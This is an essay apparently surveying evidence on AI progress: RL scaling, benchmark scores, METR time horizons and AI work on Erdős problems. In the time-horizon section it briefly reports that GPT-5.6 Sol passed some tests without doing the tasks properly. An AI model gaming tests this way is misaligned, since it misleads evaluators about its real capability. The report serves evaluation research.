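These gains were low-hanging fruit because spending started low enough to make the first tenfold increases affordable, not because the first problems were unusually easy. This would be true even if every further gain needed the same tenfold increase.

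In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord showed how quickly this advantage disappears. If RL takes 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, total training takes 1.01 times as much as pre-training alone. Ten times as much RL raises the total to 1.1 times, an increase of only 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase in RL raises it to 2 times, which is 82 per cent more, and the one after that to 11 times, which is five and a half times the previous total. From then on, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total computation by nearly ten.

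### Forecasts of a slowdown

OpenAI used ten times as much computation to train o3 as it had for o1 four months earlier, though this figure almost certainly covers only the RL stage. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calculated that if RL computation kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training computation, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow. Developers might also run short of suitable problems, but better data or algorithms could keep progress fast.

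Ord made a stronger forecast in late 2025, using OpenAI's charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Giving a model 100 times as much computation for reasoning raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent. Training it with 100 times as much RL raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent, so going from 20 to 80 would take 10,000 times as much. Ord thought there might be another jump or two beyond GPT-5, but then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs more with every use. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, also predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of spending on computation.

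Ord's estimate relies on OpenAI's charts for one competition, although comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 on other tests fitted the same pattern. It also assumes that RL methods stay about as efficient, but a better method could produce the same gain with much less computation.

### What happened to the scores

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2025, ordinary language models scored zero and reasoning models scored below 10 per cent. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85 per cent.

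The foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games without instructions, in March 2026. People can solve all of them, but the best model at the launch scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Only the 62.7 per cent is comparable with the earlier scores, because the further gain came from the change of harness.

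FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

The two FrontierMath scores come from different problem sets, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 to address errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all tiers, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The correction explains very little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would have been only about 9 per cent on the rest.

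The way people choose test problems partly explains such rises. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out that designers often select tasks because current models struggle with them. A new benchmark built this way is bound to start with low scores, and it may test models where they are unusually weak. The steep rises are good evidence that failing a new benchmark did not mean models had reached a limit, but much weaker evidence about the overall pace of progress.

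### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this problem by combining many benchmarks. It jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the rise since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. Between GPT-5 and Astra the rate was about 16 points a year, so progress did not slow in the period when Epoch AI had thought it might start to.

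But a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale and found signs of possible contamination in six of the benchmarks the scale relied on, meaning that test questions may have leaked into training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under two of three statistical methods it roughly halved the estimated contribution of rising capability to falling prices. A scale can therefore rank models reliably while measuring the gaps between them poorly, so a steady rise in points need not mean steady progress.

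It is too early to reject Ord's forecast, because he allowed for another jump or two and Astra may be one of them. But some evidence goes against his view that most further gains would need longer reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks without letting it write out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models might manage tasks of more than 7 minutes this way by 2028, and tasks of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was already near 30 minutes in September 2026.

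### When unsolved problems are broken

A model can fail a test problem because the problem is faulty. In early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, seemed to be slowing. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI audited 138 of the issues that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

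That is about 82 issues, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound issue would score about 84 per cent. By this estimate, the share of the benchmark made up of sound but unsolved issues fell from 8.7 to 2.7 per cent in those six months, which means models solved more than two thirds of the sound issues that were left. Counting every unsolved issue as hard would put that figure at only a quarter.

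The ceiling isn't exact, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass even an unfair test, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the issues in training. But the distortion gets worse as models improve. When the best score was 74.9 per cent, about 65 per cent of the unsolved issues were faulty, and when it reached 80.9 per cent, about 86 per cent were. Slow progress near the top of a benchmark can therefore look like a long tail of hard problems when most of the remaining failures are due to marking errors.

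### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Another, about eight hours long, is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster. Kwa and colleagues' method has four steps:

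1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
2. A model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or failure.
3. For each model, a statistical procedure fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent.

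The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Suppose that h is 120 minutes and β is 0.86. For a task of 24 minutes, ln 120 − ln 24 is 1.61, the exponent is −1.38 and p is 0.8. This model's 80 per cent horizon is therefore 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon.

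METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

### Success half the time and four times in five

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80 per cent horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, but it was four to six times shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for later models from METR's data file, and the ratios below are calculated from them.

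| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The apparent pace of progress can depend heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but its 80 per cent horizon was only four minutes longer. Both comparisons are uncertain, but a company that needed reliable work would have had little reason to think that capability had doubled.

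The size of the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons also suggests that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord considered a model that has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human work. Its chance of success on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50 per cent horizon, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of h. The actual gaps are larger. METR's results for GPT-5 also fit with varying difficulty. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed are like the nearly impossible problems that made the last stretch so slow in the repeated sampling experiments.

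### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 it was running out of hard tasks. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the expanded set took people 16 hours or more. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 61 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real.

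Cheating made the problem worse, because GPT-5.6 Sol passed some tests without doing the tasks properly. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The task lengths are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no valid human times for 29 per cent of the tasks and used values from experts instead. They also checked whether multiplying the human time by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. They found that 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder for models than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

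This makes the recent trend more impressive, because progress did not slow after the easy stretch, at least on these tasks. The horizon took 21 months to grow from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes, and much of that growth was across the easy stretch. The next increase, to about six hours with GPT-5.2, was nearly as large a multiple and took only a year, even though it involved harder tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026, when METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. However, METR relies partly on estimates of how long the new tasks would take people.

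### Research effort and progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that steady progress was becoming harder to sustain in several industries. They divided the rate of progress by the amount of research. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The growth rate stayed at about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, but research effort grew 18-fold. Growth per unit of research therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of nearly 7 per cent a year, or a halving about every ten years.

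The result depends on how progress is measured. Research became less productive per doubling, but a unit of research in 2014 still added far more transistors per chip than one in 1971, because each doubling adds more transistors than the one before. The same ambiguity applies to AI, where doubling the time horizon from four hours to eight adds far more human work than doubling it from four minutes to eight. Nobody has shown whether doublings or added hours correspond to equal steps in difficulty.

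### The cost of old and new capabilities

Providers of language models charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in 2020, with the more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 10 cents in 2025. But reasoning models use many more tokens per problem, so the cost of solving a problem can rise even as the price per token falls.

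In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running models on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens used by the prices at the time. The cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year, although they had too little data on SWE-bench Verified to be sure it fell there at all. The cost of running the best model available rose three- to eighteenfold a year. Both can happen at once. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

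An expensive result can become cheap quickly. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024. About 14 months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98 per cent of them at 52 cents per task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The cost fell much faster than average, but Gundlach and colleagues also found the largest falls among the most capable models.

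More recent work is less clear. Zhu estimated that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The whole fall came from new models that did more for similar prices, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the cost of a completed task. Emberson and Roodman had estimated that this cost was falling about thirteenfold a year, but Zhu's data included only 14 of the 87 models that set their trend and could not test it. Zhu also averaged over the market, while the larger estimates usually follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. A buyer who keeps switching to the best offer will save much more than the market average.

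### Do growing inputs support the low-hanging fruit claim?

The pace of progress in reasoning models depends on whether one measures it per year or per unit of effort. Progress per year did not slow, which is evidence against forecasts that the early gains would run out by 2026. But each new record has tended to cost more than the last, which supports the claim that the remaining problems were harder for the methods available at the time.

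Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects by estimating how fast scores would have risen at a fixed cost per run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores would have risen about half as fast. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the best models improved only 12 to 14 per cent faster than the cost-adjusted trend. If spending per run had stopped growing, progress would probably have slowed considerably on science questions but only a little in mathematics and programming, where RL is easiest to apply.

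However, the estimate for science is not robust. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, though seven is too few to be conclusive. These calculations also exclude the costs of model training and research staff. Including them would make progress per dollar look slower, because companies have increased that spending too.

Rising costs are less reason for pessimism because old capabilities keep getting cheaper. If a method that is too expensive this year costs a tenth as much next year, the same budget can cover problems it couldn't before. Ord is right that companies cannot scale up RL by a factor of a million again, since that would take about a million times the total training computation. But the slowdown he expects would be smaller if developers got more from each unit of computation.

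### Test scores and useful work

Even a sound benchmark may not measure usefulness. In a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

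The trial was small, and its AI tools are now old. METR repeated it with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning participants seemed to be about 18 per cent faster with AI and new ones about 4 per cent faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. Many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI. This probably kept the tasks where AI would have helped most out of the study, so the true gains may have been larger. The 2025 result is good evidence that high scores did not guarantee faster work at the time, but it is not a suitable estimate for current models.

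*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor code quality and failure to follow the projects' conventions. The models could not revise their work after criticism, as human contributors normally would. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only small repairs, so the pass rate may have overstated the amount of finished work more than the amount of useful work.

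Time horizons can also mislead because METR times people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues, so a two-hour task might take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong if the tasks can still measure how fast models are improving.

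Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating how messy each task was, based on factors such as whether conditions changed during the task or resources were limited. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. This suggests that the scores exaggerate what models can do at work but not how quickly they are improving. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the result may not extend to work that only a person can judge.

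METR has also compared AI with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of work for each further 1 per cent speedup. With up to $10,000 each, GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while two older models made no real progress. AI was more cost-effective than people only up to budgets of $3,300 at most. Because the volunteers had already made the easy improvements, this is a direct test of what models can do once the low-hanging fruit has gone. However, the estimate for people is very uncertain, and the test did not include the newest models.

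The November update tested models on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Earlier that month, a heavily redacted METR study had claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Both findings could be right, because a model that cannot choose a good research direction may still save a lot of time on programming.

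Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI performs worse on real work than on benchmarks and is also improving more slowly there. He reports that the length of the real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This contradicts Kwa and colleagues, who found similar trends for messy and clean tasks. Naam's evidence has the advantage of coming from actual work, but it covers only four months and does not come from a controlled experiment. Employees may also have given the models harder tasks as they improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. METR could settle part of the disagreement by giving successive models the same judgement tasks and asking people to mark the results without knowing which model produced them.

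## Fixed problem sets: AI on the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (died 1996), one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left many hundreds of problems, mainly in number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in an online database. By the end of August 2026 it contained 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The database is a good place to test the low-hanging fruit claim because researchers can run an AI system on the whole list and count its failures as well as its successes.

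The problems vary enormously in difficulty. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has closely followed AI's work on them, describes a hard core of famous problems that have resisted experts for decades and a long tail of obscure ones that hardly anyone has tried. A system could solve dozens of the obscure problems without making any progress on the famous ones.

### What "open" means in the database

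Bloom marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that in practice the label means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. A problem can be marked open even if nobody has seriously tried to solve it.

In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, and OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Finding those papers was useful, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems.

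In January 2026, Erdős problem 728 became the first that mathematicians credited to an AI system working alone, with no earlier solution in the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Harmonic's system Aristotle proved one version of the problem. Nobody was sure this was the version Erdős had meant, so users put the question to GPT-5.2 Pro and then used Aristotle to produce a second proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem minor and reports that mathematicians generally regard that month's solutions as low-hanging fruit.

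### Aletheia's 700 problems

Google DeepMind had already run Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then marked open, from 2 to 9 December 2025. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and a team of mathematicians graded them.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the built-in checker passed | 212 |
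| Answers the mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 |

More than two thirds of the 200 were wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but worthless, because they answered a faulty or misread version of the problem, often a trivial one. Of the 13 that answered the intended question, five pointed to a published solution. Aletheia seems to have worked out four more itself, but someone had already published solutions to those problems. Only four seemed to be new, and two of those solved just part of a problem.

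The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine as experts found earlier ones. Feng and colleagues found searching for earlier solutions harder than checking the proofs. A 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question that China had used in 2012 to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

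Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". They thought the right expert could easily have solved any of them, except possibly number 1051, which mathematicians and AI later generalised in a research paper. Aletheia's successes therefore showed that the database contained neglected easy problems, but were poor evidence about problems that experts had tried and failed to solve.

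Aletheia may have solved a few more problems than the table shows, because nobody graded the 488 answers that the built-in checker rejected. Even so, four apparently new solutions from 700 problems is a success rate of about 0.6 per cent, and a reader who saw only the four solutions could not have known that rate.

### AlphaProof Nexus and computer-checked proofs

Google DeepMind avoided most of the grading in its next sweep by using Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In May 2026, its AlphaProof Nexus agent attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems that contributors to a public collection had written in Lean, and resolved nine.

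Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine results covered only seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same problem. They count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth is resolved depends on what Erdős meant by "density". AlphaProof Nexus settled two of the three parts of the sixth and only a variant of the seventh. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a mathematician still has to judge whether that statement is what Erdős asked.

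The number of solved problems in the whole database rose faster than either sweep would suggest, from 483 early in 2026 to 565 at the end of August. People solved some of the additional problems, and somebody found existing solutions to others. Tao set up a public wiki to track AI's contributions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted more entries on it for literature searches, and for translating known proofs into Lean, than for AI working alone.

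### Famous problems

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Until then, it was reasonable to believe that AI could solve only the easy Erdős problems. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem.

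An outside group including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked and simplified the proof, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) notes that the model had used methods from algebraic number theory that combinatorics specialists did not usually use. Bloom, who had previously criticised people for treating his database as a test of AI progress, called the solutions to this problem and two other famous ones, numbers 146 and 183, a "watershed moment".

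More systematic evidence came in June from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not yet published, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. The first batch, in February, was an informal trial. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected public models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions.

For the second batch of ten problems, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and about 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven problems received at least one passing grade. One proof, about randomly driven differential equations, impressed the referees because its approach differed from the human solution. But no system made substantial progress on one metric geometry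 problem, and the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled a published result. Three systems solved one problem by adapting its author's proof of a similar one, and several of the solutions borrowed his wording without citing him.

Abouzaid and colleagues had also screened the problems. In late April, the contributors gave them to several leading models for up to 30 minutes each, and the models solved none of the ten. About a month later, stronger systems with more time solved seven, so the early failures did not show a lasting limit, as was also the case with ARC-AGI-3.

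On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results found by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. The problems came from several fields, including group theory, coding theory and cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that none of them had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. After that it was no longer possible to argue that AI was solving only problems nobody had cared about, but there was still no way to tell how often it succeeded on hard ones.

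### Tao's criticisms of the evidence

In a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, which he published as an essay, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complained that most of the evidence about AI in mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. He had four main criticisms:

- Reporting bias: companies and researchers announce successes and not failures.
- Cost: they often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used.
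- Human help: it is unclear how far mathematicians guided the model.
- Contamination: part or all of a solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.

OpenAI's ten results are open to the first of these. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, understood the company to be saying that it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem. He pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

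Published papers have the same bias. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) examined almost 33,000 mathematics papers posted from March to August 2026. The papers that disclosed substantive use of AI included 717 records of named open problems and described 71 per cent of them as fully resolved. This is much higher than AI's success rate on open problems, because people seldom write papers about failed attempts. Jin and colleagues also did not check the claimed solutions.

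In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data, used their ideas and spent some $15 million on computing, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denied this. If the allegations were true, the result would be much weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

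### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom designed a benchmark to answer most of these criticisms. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting of the 652 open problems. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. His selection is subjective and reflects his own interests, but he made it before anyone knew the results.

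Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works alone and offline, with mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checks that the model proved exactly the right statement and added no assumptions.

This removes three of Tao's four criticisms. Adamczewski and Bloom report the result for every conjecture, the budget is fixed and public, and nobody helps the model. Since all models face the same conditions, readers can also compare them. Contamination is a harder problem. No complete solution to any of the 68 existed in August 2026, so a model could not have memorised one. It could still combine known ideas in a way that people had overlooked, and experts may need a long time to decide how much of a solution is new.

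A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 an attempt, Astra's result works out to roughly $10,000 per solution. That is cheap for an important open problem, but Astra was unlikely to solve any particular one.

The requirement to use Lean may make the models look weaker than they are. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 and still use up its budget before finishing the Lean proof.

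The score also depended on the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom charged Astra at an older model's lower prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's own, and its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In this run Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but this did not count because it was over the limit. With a $500 limit, its score would have been three.

### What happened when Astra tried again

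Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, usually with more money and sometimes with a different setup. Astra solved two more conjectures, bringing the total to five. The table counts all completed attempts, including those in the benchmark run, on the 61 conjectures that Astra tried more than once.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
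| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3 per cent. If every conjecture had been equally hard, with a 7.3 per cent chance of success per attempt, the chance of solving one at least once in n attempts would have been 1 − 0.927^n. Astra averaged slightly more than three attempts per conjecture, which gives a chance of about 21 per cent each, so it should have solved about 13 of the 61. It solved five, because many of its successes were repeat solutions of the same conjectures. It succeeded in all six attempts on number 74, which would have had a chance of about one in seven million if the conjectures had been equally hard.

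This calculation is weakened by differences in the budgets and the number of attempts. If the researchers returned more often to conjectures that Astra had already solved, 7.3 per cent is too high and so is the prediction of 13. Dividing the conjectures by their result in the benchmark run, and counting only the other attempts, gives a comparison that doesn't depend on how often the researchers tried each conjecture. On the three that Astra solved in that run, including the one over budget, it succeeded in 9 of 11 other attempts. On the 58 that it failed to solve, it succeeded in 2 of 120, a difference far too big to be luck.

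So even among problems that an expert had chosen for their difficulty, Astra solved a few easily and could not solve most at these budgets. One attempt at each conjecture produced three solutions, and more than $180,000 of further attempts added only two. Both results fit the unequal-difficulty model.

Astra failed all 172 attempts at the other 56 conjectures, so by the 3/n rule used earlier for driverless cars, its average success rate on them is probably below about 2 per cent per attempt. The failures are much weaker evidence about any single conjecture. Even if Astra had a 60 per cent chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about 1 time in 16.

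The repeated attempts also make the comparison between models more convincing, since a difference of two solutions to none could be luck. Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models each failed on both. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's solutions to each of these conjectures included three distinct arguments.

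### Were the five conjectures easy all along?

Conjecture 1, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) are an example. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes, provided that n is large enough.

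Conjecture 126 concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a better lower bound. Astra proved that the number grows at least as fast as the square root of n, a very large improvement. Its proofs were fairly short and used only elementary methods.

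In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós proposed Conjecture 548, that a network with enough links must contain every tree-shaped network of a given size. One survey called it one of the most tantalising problems in its field. Astra's proof was again surprisingly short. Bloom thought the proof of 571 was the most difficult of the five, and said mathematicians would need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

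Several of these problems were low-hanging fruit for Astra, although Bloom had chosen them because they looked hard. A problem's reputation for difficulty was a poor guide to whether the method could solve it. Obscurity explained Aletheia's results but can't explain Astra's, because mathematicians had worked on most of the 68 problems for decades.

### Two other fixed sets

Epoch AI has another collection of open problems, this time from many areas of mathematics. Their proposers and referees rated each one in advance by how important a solution would be. Yang-Hui He gives the results as of autumn 2026. AI had solved 10 of 49, half of them alone and half with people:

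- 6 of the 22 rated "moderately interesting"
- 2 of the 18 rated "solid result"
- 1 of the 6 rated "major advance"
- 1 of the 3 rated "breakthrough"

AI solved 20 per cent of the problems with the lower two ratings and 22 per cent of those with the upper two, so the more important problems were no less likely to be solved. The upper group has only nine problems, far too few for a firm conclusion, and importance is not the same as difficulty. Still, the results don't support the idea that AI was solving only the minor problems.

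Another remedy for reporting bias is to choose problems at random. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three models in turn. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the last failed attempt at each.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
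| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 | 41 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 | 22 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 | 18 per cent |

The solve rate fell even though each model was stronger than the one before and could build on its work. This is what one would expect if the easy conjectures were settled first. The answers also became less routine. About 60 per cent of the counterexamples from the first two models that passed a check by another copy of the model were standard examples that any specialist would try. Those from the third model typically needed a less obvious construction or a more involved argument.

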